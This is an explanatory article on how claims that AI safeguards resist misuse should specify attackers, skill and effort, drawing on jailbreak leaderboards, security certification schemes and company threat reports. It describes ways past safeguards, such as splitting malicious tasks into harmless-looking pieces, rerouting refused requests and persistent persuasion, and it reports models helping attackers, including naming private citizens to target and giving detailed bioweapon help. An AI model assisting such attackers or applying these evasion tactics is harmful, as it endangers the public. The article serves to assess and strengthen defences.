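# Which attackers a claim of robustness to AI misuse must cover

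## What a claim of robustness to misuse says

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people. The developers of the most capable models worry most about cyberattacks and about weapons that kill many people, chiefly biological and chemical ones. Knowledge that helps honest users can also help dishonest ones. For example, a model that helps a hospital's IT staff find a security flaw in their own software could help a criminal find it first. Developers therefore add safeguards to their models and publish statements, called robustness claims, about how well those safeguards resist misuse. A complete claim specifies the attackers, how much effort they make, and the harmful help they will not get from the model, but few claims are complete.

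A claim that a model is robust to misuse can be true for one attacker and false for another. Suppose the maker of a model called Heron announces, "Our safeguards are robust." An office worker asks Heron how to make a nerve agent, rewords the question twice, and gives up after three refusals. Someone who breaks AI safeguards for a living works on the same model for twelve days and finds a method that gets full answers to most of the questions on her list.

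Real models show the same split. FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in Berkeley, attacked four leading models and reported the counts in a press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Each model faced 1,000 attacks that software had assembled at random and 500 that experts had guided. On xAI's Grok 4.5, the random attacks produced 63 techniques that each worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in some field, while the experts produced 385 with half as many attacks. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the counts were 18 and 231. Neither kind of search broke Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls this "not a certificate of safety", since the result covers only the attacks that FAR.AI ran.

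### Safeguards and the ways past them

A safeguard is anything that stops or limits harmful use. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Monitoring looks for patterns of misuse after the fact, account bans remove people who keep trying, and identity checks make it harder for them to come back. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sorts safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards keep an attacker who has access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards deny the attacker access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective as new attacks appear.

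Classifiers are smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and block the harmful ones. They sometimes block harmless ones and miss harmful ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably innocent requests that the company sets its classifiers to block so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that honest users would meet more refusals.

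A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biology or hacking, though what counts as "most" is disputed. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully jailbreak-proof. If that is right, "robust" cannot mean unbreakable, so a claim of robustness is meaningful only if it specifies which attackers it covers.

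Developers test their safeguards by red-teaming, which means attacking them with permission. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024), a scheme for judging how likely a given misuse is, describes red-teamers as people whose task is to think like an adversary. Their results often appear as an attack success rate, which may be the share of attack attempts that worked or the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer. FAR.AI's random search on Grok 4.5 succeeded in about 6% of its attacks, but each successful attack got harmful answers to more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. A company could accurately report either figure, so readers need to know which one it chose.

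The rate also means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 4% per attempt, that chance is about 46% over fifteen attempts and 87% over fifty. Real attempts are not independent, because a good attacker learns from each failure, while a novice who repeats himself may be blocked every time. Still, the calculation shows why a success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. The AI safety startup Gray Swan does this for a different kind of attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model processes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and one of Nvidia's open models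 94.3% of the time.

### Harm, attacker, effort and outcome

The AI Security Institute asks developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must achieve, and says it is valuable to name the attackers and the assumptions as well. A usable claim specifies the harm, the attacker, how much effort the attacker is allowed, and the outcome the safeguards prevent. If a claim leaves any of these open, its meaning can change after someone breaks the model.

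A claim of robustness to misuse has to name a harm more specific than "cyber" or "biology". Anthropic's July 2026 account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards lists what the classifiers should block, such as ransomware and other malicious software, and what they should let through, such as debugging and installing security patches. Scams that involve no malicious software fall outside these classifiers. So getting Fable 5 to write a fraudulent letter is misuse, but it doesn't refute a claim about ransomware.

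To specify the attacker, the developer has to describe people rather than the model. Goldstein and Sastry point out that the likelihood of misuse depends on the model and on the skills, resources and intentions of those who attempt it, all of which are hard to find out. Researchers have defined formal attacker levels for this purpose, but even a rough description helps. For example, specifying "a person with no training in biology, working alone" rules out most of the ways a claim could mislead.

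Effort covers an attacker's time, money, accounts and number of attempts. It belongs in the claim because a defence that withstands an afternoon of attacks may fail over a month. According to iAfrica, Gray Swan's tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure.

People disagree more than one would expect about which outcome counts as a successful attack. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots in which Fable 5 appeared to give useful information on explosives, chemistry and cybersecurity. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, since a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful assistance. That may be right, but the two sides were applying different tests. A claim that had defined the outcome beforehand would have settled which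 test was the right one, which further screenshots could not do.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a claim with every part specified. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a given setting, and this one is written for a hypothetical developer. The harm is large-scale and comes about by one particular route, which the paper leaves abstract. The attacker is a novice, a "lone wolf" with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000. His effort counts as an attempt only if he spends more than two weeks on it. The claimed outcome is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not raise the expected harm above a threshold, *T*.

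To estimate risk from effort, experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to harm. Red-teamers try to get these requests answered, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). Each red-teamer's results give a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. If the system would have banned a red-teamer's account, the developer adds the time a real attacker would need to regain access. The developer uses these curves to adjust a second curve, *S*(*t*), the probability that a novice who works for a time *t* succeeds in the attack. Novices persist for different lengths of time, so the risk from a typical attempt is the average of *S*(*t*) over those times. Safeguards lower this risk by increasing the time needed to reach any given probability of success. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that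 would exist if the assistant had never been released.

The inputs to such a model are partly expert guesses, and Clymer and colleagues offer theirs as one possible path among others. What carries over to less elaborate claims is that effort becomes a quantity with units. Heron's maker could write something much shorter along the same lines:

> A person with no training in biology and less than $30,000, working alone for up to four weeks, will get useful answers to at most one in twenty of a fixed set of requests about making a biological weapon.

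An outsider can test that sentence and see what it leaves out. It doesn't cover trained biologists or cyberattacks. Like any claim about safeguards on users, it also doesn't cover thieves who copy the model or the company's own executives, who may be able to run the model with the safeguards off.

### Two kinds of skill

"Expert" can refer to two kinds of skill. Domain skill is knowledge of the harmful field itself, such as biology or hacking, while jailbreaking skill is the ability to find or adapt ways past a model's safeguards. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other. The woman who broke Heron in twelve days is an expert at breaking models, but she may lack the domain skill to use the answers. Anthropic separates the two skills in a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. One axis measures whether the model's output would speed up experts in the field or help only novices.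 Another measures how much skill with language models a person needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack. A jailbreak can score high on one axis and low on the other.

| | Little jailbreaking skill | Much jailbreaking skill |
|---|---|---|
| **Little domain skill** | A curious novice: the office worker who asks, meets a refusal and stops | A hobbyist jailbreaker: a student who breaks models for sport and cannot tell a sound laboratory method from nonsense |
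| **Much domain skill** | A working biologist: knows what to ask and would spot a wrong answer, but has never tried to get past a refusal | A well-funded team with both skills: trained biologists and full-time jailbreakers, with money for months of work |

The hobbyist fails because he cannot use the answers he gets from the model, whereas the biologist fails because she does not get the answers she could use. How badly the hobbyist fails depends on the quality of the model's output. On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak rates lower if it yields a mixture of good and bad output that only an expert could sort, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. As models become more reliable, the hobbyist's lack of expertise limits him less.

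The biologist can overcome her handicap faster. She needs years to pass on her training, but she may need only minutes to copy someone else's jailbreak if it is public and simple to use. That moves her across the table without her having learned anything about language models. The two of them could also meet and work together.

Claims tend to specify one of the two skills and leave the other mostly unspecified. Clymer and colleagues define a novice by money and inexperience in the harmful field. Their definition does not cover skill with language models, though they do require red-teamers to be more competent on average than the novices they stand in for. FAR.AI's comparison varied jailbreaking skill but did not test whether anyone could have acted on the answers. Neither choice is a mistake, but a reader who equates the "novice" in one claim with the "low-effort attacker" in another will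 compare results about different people.

### How strong the attacker must be

The four-part form does not specify which attacker a developer should name. The least demanding position is that it is enough to stop opportunists, who try because the model is at hand and leave when it refuses. The argument for this position is that stronger safeguards also affect honest users. For example, after researchers at Amazon reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

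A more demanding position is that safeguards must hold against determined people outside governments, such as a lone attacker or a small group prepared to work for weeks. Such people keep trying after a refusal, and they may gain more from a model than a state does, since a state can employ its own specialists. The attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example is of this kind. The strategy in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* also fits, although the company does not define it by a type of attacker. Anthropic wrote that it aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce, keep any others narrow, and catch successful attacks by monitoring.

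The strictest position is that safeguards must hold against the best experts, including those funded by a government. The argument is that an expert has to discover a jailbreak only once, and if it gets out, people with none of the expert's skill can use it until the developer blocks it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that some of the jailbreaks that worked in FAR.AI's tests used building blocks already available on public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes.

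## Ranking attackers by skill, time and resources

No safe, bank card or power station can resist everyone, so the engineers who design them decide early which attackers to plan for. Some describe the attacker in words, and others add up points for skill, time and equipment. AI developers can borrow these methods to say which attackers their safeguards will stop, but each method needs changes before it can be applied to jailbreaks.

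### Naming the attacker

Safe ratings are the simplest of these rankings. UL (2009), an American product-testing company, sorts burglary-resistant safes into classes such as TL-15, TRTL-30 and TXTL-60X6. TL means that testers attack the safe with tools, TRTL adds torches, and TXTL adds explosives. The number is how many minutes of attack the safe must survive. Testers attack both the door and the body in classes ending in X6, but only the door and front face in the others. According to the retailer Dean Safe, the clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, so a burglary involving fifteen minutes of rated attack would take longer than fifteen minutes.

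An owner can compare those minutes with the time that guards need to arrive. Developers could rate safeguards in hours of expert work for the same reason. If a provider's staff take two days to notice an attacker, safeguards that hold for seven hours are not enough. Testing a model's chat window but not its API is like testing the door but not the body.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides which attackers a nuclear plant must defend against. Since 1979, its regulations have included a "design basis threat", which describes the people who might try to sabotage a plant or steal nuclear material, and whom operators must defend against "with high assurance". The rule (eCFR) describes a violent assault by well-trained people with military skills, who may come as a single group through one entry point or as several groups through several. Operators base their sites' defences on this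 threat, as the NRC explained in the Federal Register (2007).

The threat changes over time. In 2005, Congress gave the NRC criteria for revising the assumed threat, and in 2007 the NRC responded by assuming attackers who could operate in several teams, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*. Congress also required "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock attacking force tests the guards. For other countries, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, from the UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA, provides a step-by-step method that covers computer security as well as physical attacks.

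Under this system an operator can't make its job easier by choosing a weaker attacker to defend against. AI developers mostly choose for themselves which attackers to defend against, but their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, advises them in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) to state how skilled those attackers are.

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the computers that run factories and power grids, defines four security levels. The descriptions here follow ISAGCA, an alliance within the automation engineers' society ISA. Level 1 protects against "casual or coincidental" violations. Level 2 protects against deliberate attackers with simple means, low resources, generic skills and low motivation. Level 3 protects against attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and moderate motivation. Level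 4 protects against attackers with the same kind of skills but extended resources and high motivation.

These definitions contain no numbers, so two assessors could disagree about what "moderate resources" are. Their advantage is that engineers distinguish the level they aim for from the level they achieve. A plant owner sets a target level for each zone, which IEC describes as a grouping of assets based on risk. A supplier states the level its product can reach, and the finished system achieves a level that may differ from both. An AI model can also fall short of its target. Heron's maker could aim to stop experts, build a classifier capable of stopping them, and then exempt so many business customers that experts get in through those accounts.

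The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) argues that off-the-shelf components should meet at least security level 2, because level 1 covers only casual or coincidental misuse. A similar objection applies to the view that AI safeguards need only stop opportunists.

### People, time and money

A ladder with numbers is easier to test. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, supplied some in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on protecting the parameters of AI models from thieves. Its authors defined five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the size of a single operation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reused the definitions for the theft of research ideas:

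| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1:** amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| **OC2:** professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
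| **OC3:** cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with much less skill and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| **OC4:** standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover |
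| **OC5:** top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The titles are only examples, and the definitions take precedence. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers the handful of operations that those states care about most.

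RAND wrote this scale for theft and excluded misuse through a model's normal interface, so applying it to jailbreaks causes two problems. First, OC3 includes insiders because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a crime syndicate, but an employee who can run the model with its safeguards off doesn't need a jailbreak. Second, RAND assumes that attackers at each level have all the capacities of those at lower levels, but a hobbyist jailbreaker and a working biologist can each do something the other can't.

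The amounts of time and money still apply, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show that the same set of attackers can be used for two assets that need different defences. The experts they consulted also judged several kinds of theft feasible even for OC1 attackers, including some that exploit the defender's mistakes, such as exposed credentials and badly configured systems. A misconfigured safeguard could likewise let a casual user through, even if it was built to stop experts.

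### Scoring an attack in points

While RAND starts from the attacker, evaluators under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, start from an attack and work out how strong an attacker it needs. They call the result its "attack potential". The Common Criteria manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), gives points for five factors: the time needed to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out; expertise, meaning general knowledge of the field; knowledge of the particular product, from public facts to closely held secrets; the window of opportunity, meaning the access the attack requires, including the risk of detection; and equipment.

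Two jailbreaks of Heron illustrate the table. An outside expert finds one in seven hours on an ordinary laptop, and a team takes two months to find the other, also with ordinary equipment.

| Factor | Points | Expert, seven hours | Team, two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, three months 10, rising to 19 for more than six months | 0 | 7 |
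| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 | 6 | 6 or 8 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **6 or 7** | **13 to 25** |

An attack with a total of 0 to 9 requires only an attacker with "Basic" potential. A total of 10 to 13 requires Enhanced-Basic potential, 14 to 19 Moderate, 20 to 24 High, and 25 or more Beyond High. Common Criteria has five grades of vulnerability assessment. The first two require resistance to Basic attackers, the third to Enhanced-Basic, the fourth to Moderate, and the fifth to High.

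The seven-hour jailbreak rates as Basic, so Heron's safeguard fails all five grades. The manual gives no points for the first day, so the expert's seven hours add nothing to the rating. If she had spread them over a week, the attack would have gained one point and the safeguard would still have failed.

The two-month jailbreak is harder to rate. "Multiple experts" applies only if the attack needs experts in strictly different fields, so a team of only jailbreakers gets 6 points, and a team that also needs biologists gets 8. The window of opportunity matters more, scoring 0 if the team runs no risk of detection and 10 if the attack needs a month or more of access that the provider might notice and cut off. Depending on those two choices, the total is 13, 15, 23 or 25, and each total gets a different rating, from Enhanced-Basic to Beyond High. If this is the easiest attack that anyone finds,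 the safeguard passes only the lowest two grades at 13 points and all five at 25.

Most of that difference comes from monitoring. A developer who wants the higher rating has to show that its staff would probably have caught the team, and it can't show this if it told staff to ignore the team's accounts during the test. The manual also warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for the technology, so the ratings are better for comparing jailbreaks than for measuring safety.

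A pass at one grade gives little assurance against stronger attackers. FMV's *Scheme Note 22 Vulnerability Assessment*, guidance from a Swedish certification body, explains that an assessment at the second grade assures resistance to Basic attackers and doesn't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. Evaluators also search less thoroughly at the lower grades, so they may find nothing because they didn't look far enough. Under the manual, they are expected at the first two grades to know the weaknesses in public bulletins and on security mailing lists. From the third grade upwards, this extends to conference papers and university theses.

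### Where jailbreaks don't fit

These methods would help AI developers mainly by making them decide which attacks must fail before anyone adds up points. Under the Common Criteria manual, the person who writes a security claim must list those attacks, score the attacker assumed in each, and claim resistance at least as high as the highest score. "Our safeguards are robust" would not meet these requirements, because Heron's maker would have to decide whether the list includes the two-month team.

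The scoring itself is a problem because people can freely copy a jailbreak. If someone posts the two-month jailbreak on a public forum, and it is simple to use, the next person needs no expertise or inside knowledge and less than a day. By the same table, the score falls from as much as 25 to 0. The manual partly allows for this. It assumes that whoever finds an attack can write a script to repeat it, and it mentions free attack tools that require little expertise.

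Smartcard evaluators score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of exploiting it, according to slides by GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices. Someone who follows published instructions would score 0 for expertise and 0 for knowledge when exploiting the attack, even if the finder scored highly on both. Jailbreaks need two scores as well, and once a jailbreak is public, a claim about amateurs has to rest on the lower score, for exploiting it. The gap can also matter for a secret jailbreak. RAND points out that states reuse the attack tools they develop, so each further operation costs them much less than the first.

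Chance is another difficulty, because the same jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose a jailbreak works on Heron once in every 200 attempts, and an attacker can make 20 attempts an hour. He needs ten hours on average to succeed. The Common Criteria manual uses the same sort of average to estimate that an intruder needs about 42 hours to guess a PIN.

The time an attacker needs varies widely around the average. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an attacker needs *n* = ln(1 − *q*) / ln(1 − *p*) attempts to have a probability *q* of at least one success. For this jailbreak, *n* is about 21 for a 10% chance and about 459 for a 90% chance. So if a thousand people try, about a hundred succeed within about an hour, and about a hundred are still trying after 23 hours. RAND gives the same warning about its own estimates, each of which covers a single operation.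 A rating for jailbreaks should therefore state a probability as well as a time, for example that at most 10% of experts succeed within forty hours.

Common Criteria evaluators test one identified version of a product, but an AI model's provider may change its safeguards every week. GlobalPlatform notes that smartcards are often hard to update, while connected devices often get regular patches. AI models resemble the connected devices. The manual has a rule that seems to help the provider. If a system's owner changes its secret key every week and an attack on the key takes two weeks, the attacker has no window of opportunity and the attack doesn't count.

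But a new key makes all the work on the old one useless, whereas work on an old version of a classifier may still be useful after an update. Much of what the team learned in its first month might still work in its second. An update could even make the team's task easier if the developer loosened the classifier to spare honest users. The developer can check by retrying the old jailbreaks on every new version, and it should label its ratings with a version and a date.

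Finally, a provider can watch its attackers and ban them. A banned account is like a device that breaks when someone tampers with it, which Common Criteria covers. The evaluator counts how many devices an attacker needs, and rates the window of opportunity "easy" for fewer than ten and "moderate" for ten to ninety-nine.

Suppose that only an expert can find and use the jailbreak that works once in 200 attempts. Without bans, her attack takes ten hours and scores 0 for time, 6 for expertise and 0 for access. If Heron's maker bans each account after twenty attempts and she needs a day to set up another, an attack of average length uses ten accounts and lasts between nine and ten days. This adds 2 points for time and 4 for access. The total rises from 6 to 12, so a safeguard that failed every grade now passes the lowest two, but this improvement depends entirely on how hard it is to get a new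 account.

Bans don't make an attack impossible, though. The manual lets evaluators dismiss an attack if regular patrols would catch the attacker before he finished, but not if he can reach the product over a network.

### Four levels of attacker

With these changes, a scale for jailbreaks needs only four levels: casual user, persistent amateur, determined expert and state-backed team. It ranks attackers by how well they can get past safeguards and how much effort they can put in.

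The casual user has no counterpart in RAND's scale, since even OC1 describes someone with security expertise who works for several days. Level 1 of IEC 62443 is a closer match. The office worker who rewords his question twice and stops is a casual user. He doesn't look for jailbreaks, so a public one helps him only if someone sends it to him.

The persistent amateur can't invent a jailbreak, but he looks for public ones and can copy them and keep trying for weeks. OC1's limits of several days and $1,000 are too low for him. The "lone wolf" in Clymer and colleagues' safety case fits him better. Common Criteria evaluators give no points for motivation because they find it hard to turn into a probability, but for a jailbreak, the developer can measure it as the hours a person is willing to spend.

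Determined experts can find new jailbreaks or adapt old ones. This level combines OC2 with OC3, excluding OC3's insiders. It covers both a lone specialist and a criminal group of ten. Both jailbreaks scored above belong here if the two-month team is small and has no government backing. Because the level is so wide, a claim about determined experts should also state how many hours they spend.

State-backed teams correspond to OC4 and OC5. They can employ specialists of every kind, work for years and keep what they find secret. Under Common Criteria, a team that spends more than six months and needs experts in several fields scores 27 points before access or equipment is counted, which puts it in the Beyond High category. Even the top Common Criteria grade requires resistance only to High, so a developer who claims robustness to state-backed teams is claiming more than Common Criteria requires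 of any product.

| Level | People | Time and money | Jailbreaks they can use | Closest levels elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Casual user** | One person with no jailbreaking skill | Under an hour, no money | None, beyond rewording a request | IEC 62443 level 1 |
| **Persistent amateur** | One person with little jailbreaking skill | Up to four weeks, less than $30,000 | Any that are public | Between OC1 and OC2 in effort; IEC 62443 level 2 |
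| **Determined expert** | One to ten people, at least one of them a skilled jailbreaker | Up to several months, up to $1 million | Public ones and new ones of their own | OC2 and the outside attackers in OC3; IEC 62443 level 3 |
| **State-backed team** | A hundred or more specialists with government support | A year or more, $10 million or more | Public ones and a private stock that they build up | OC4 and OC5; IEC 62443 level 4 |

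The boundaries are judgements, as RAND's are, and some attackers fall between levels. A private group of thirty, for example, is too large for the third level, so the cautious choice is to place it in the fourth.

This scale doesn't measure domain skill, so a claim of robustness has to specify it separately. A claim that covers "persistent amateurs, including trained biologists" is much harder to support than one that covers only "persistent amateurs without biological training."

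Each attacker level also has to include whatever is public on the day of the attack, so a claim of robustness to persistent amateurs may become false within days if someone publishes a simple universal jailbreak.

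## What is known about the people who misuse models

Some idea of how hard real misusers try makes it easier to choose among these four levels. Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. The rest comes from experiments in which volunteers or professional testers stand in for attackers.

### What the companies have caught

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. The people behind them carried out scams, hacking and covert propaganda, or worked for repressive governments, and they mostly used AI to speed up methods they already had. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), misusers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and some use several AI models. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers*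 (2026) lists romance scammers, influence operations and people linked to Chinese law enforcement among those OpenAI had banned. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes propagandists who asked ChatGPT for posts, code to automate their logins and help with their work reports.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about forty cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The actors include suspected state spies, criminals, spyware vendors, propaganda institutions and lone activists. Other companies have seen parts of the same activity. According to Anthropic, Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a hotel-WiFi attack used by suspected Russian spies in one of these cases, and Google has published a tracker of attempts to copy the abilities of AI models.

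The people in Anthropic's cases dealt with its safeguards in several ways:

| What they did | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simply asked | One person in Kenya ordered political tweets in batches of 50 | Anthropic mentions no refusals |
| Asked again after a refusal | A user linked to Chinese state security wanted a report on potential troublemakers | Claude named ten private citizens to target |
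| Hid the purpose and split up the work | Engineers in Yemen spread work on missile guidance over many sessions | Safeguards blocked many requests, but not all |
| Used a weaker model | A researcher planned bird flu experiments with two older Claude models | Mostly clerical help |
| Used stolen access | A hacktivist worked for a month on other people's API keys | Access to at least 14 organisations |
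| Searched for new techniques | An AI lab sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to extract Claude's reasoning | Most failed, and the lab reused the ones that worked |

Only the AI lab clearly searched systematically for new techniques, and it wanted training data for its own model rather than help with a weapon. Anthropic doesn't mention anyone copying a public jailbreak, although FAR.AI found the building blocks for one easy to get. Anthropic doesn't publish everything these people typed, so some of them may have copied one.

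Splitting up the work seems to help attackers more than arguing with a refusal. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when he broke the work into small, harmless-looking pieces. Russian-language operators did the same with ChatGPT, asking for help with malware step by step after OpenAI's safeguards blocked their direct requests, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. OpenAI linked this kind of work to one operator who managed several accounts.

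Other attackers pay someone else to deal with the safeguards. Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. Its developer had set it up to send a competitor's model any request that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the developer was back within days. These virologists are like the working biologist in the earlier table, except that they didn't need to learn how to get past a refusal because the software did it for them.

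These cases affect how useful a robustness claim is. If Heron's maker still sells last year's model, which has weaker safeguards, attackers can use that one instead, and a claim about the new model won't cover that misuse.

### A lone propagandist and a team of spies

The Kenyan case required no apparent skill with language models. One person chose the topics, hashtags and talking points, then asked Claude to make the tweets sound like spontaneous comments from ordinary people. Many tweets praised the energy minister for stopping an electricity price rise, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The person also advertised shops this way. Anthropic investigated after a tip from OpenAI. It found no sign that the tweets had influenced any real people, so it placed the campaign in the lowest of six categories for reach.

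In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it suspects was state-sponsored. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that the group broke into government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries. The group connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to freely available hacking tools, so that the model could run commands and decide what to do next instead of only giving advice. The certification company AI CERTs reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, but adds that some researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation.

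Guru and colleagues at Anthropic compared GTG-1002 with other hackers. They studied 832 accounts the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. GTG-1002 scored 100. It used 30 attack techniques, but dozens of medium-risk users each used about as many. GTG-1002 stood out because it had built software that let the model chain those techniques together.

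Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues say that better detection may explain part of the rise. Their scores measure how much the model helped and how much damage could follow, but not how hard anyone worked to get past a refusal. They therefore can't show whether the most dangerous users were also the best jailbreakers.

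By spring 2026, one person could run a campaign that looked like the work of a team. The hacktivist with the stolen keys attacked 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations. They used Claude to develop a new way into websites and to manage a group of AI agents, and built a search engine that exposed people linked to a political movement. The hacktivist would rank far below GTG-1002 on a scale based on head count and money, so a developer that plans only for well-funded teams could miss attackers like this one.

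### What novices can do with a model

Threat reports can't show what the people they describe would have achieved without AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) investigates this question in a trial of 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants did the tasks on a computer ("in silico"), so nobody handled any organisms.

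Ten participants from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with AI or without it. People working without AI could search the web but had to avoid AI-generated search results. People working with AI could use OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models, and could check one model's answer against another's. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

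Across eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That ratio could describe a rise from 5% to 21% correct or one from 20% to 83%. Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so many of the participants were not getting the best results the models could give.

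Safeguards did not hinder participants in the trial much. Of them, 89.6% reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, which can serve both medicine and weapons. That figure is self-reported, and participants were answering test questions, not openly asking for a weapon. They also used models from 2025, which had weaker biological safeguards than Fable 5. The participants were novices in biology, but some had experience testing language models and may not have been novices in jailbreaking.

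The trial had other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some people in the web-only condition secretly used AI. Good answers on a computer also don't prove that someone could do the work in a laboratory. A separate trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), examined laboratory work directly.

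Unlike Zhang's participants, who had no need to hide bad intentions, testers at the AI safety company Alice played lone attackers in February 2026. They sought help with biological weapons and explosives from several leading models, using only conversation and persuasion, with no technical jailbreaks. At first they only hinted at what they wanted. Specialists with doctorates in chemistry or biology reviewed the answers and counted an answer as a failure if it was both highly unsafe and practical enough to act on.

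*Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* (Klempner, 2026) describes a 54-page conversation in which a model gave detailed help with every stage from acquiring dangerous biological material to spreading it. In another conversation, a model refused a request about an explosive device, then granted it after a trivial change of wording. Klempner doesn't name the models that failed or say how often such attempts succeeded, and he works for Alice, which has a commercial interest in the problem. His results still show that such attempts can succeed, and that persistence differs from jailbreaking skill. An office worker who gives up after three refusals would never continue for 54 pages, but a persistent amateur might.

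### The case for worrying about low effort

Several writers think the greatest danger comes from people with little skill, because there are so many of them. Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* compares them to "script kiddies", who attack computers with tools that other people wrote. The essay argues that virologists and bridge engineers, who already know how to do terrible things, also develop a professional conscience during their years of training. Someone who gets the same ability from a model has had no such training. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a real case, in which a criminal with only basic coding skills sold ransomware that AI had written.

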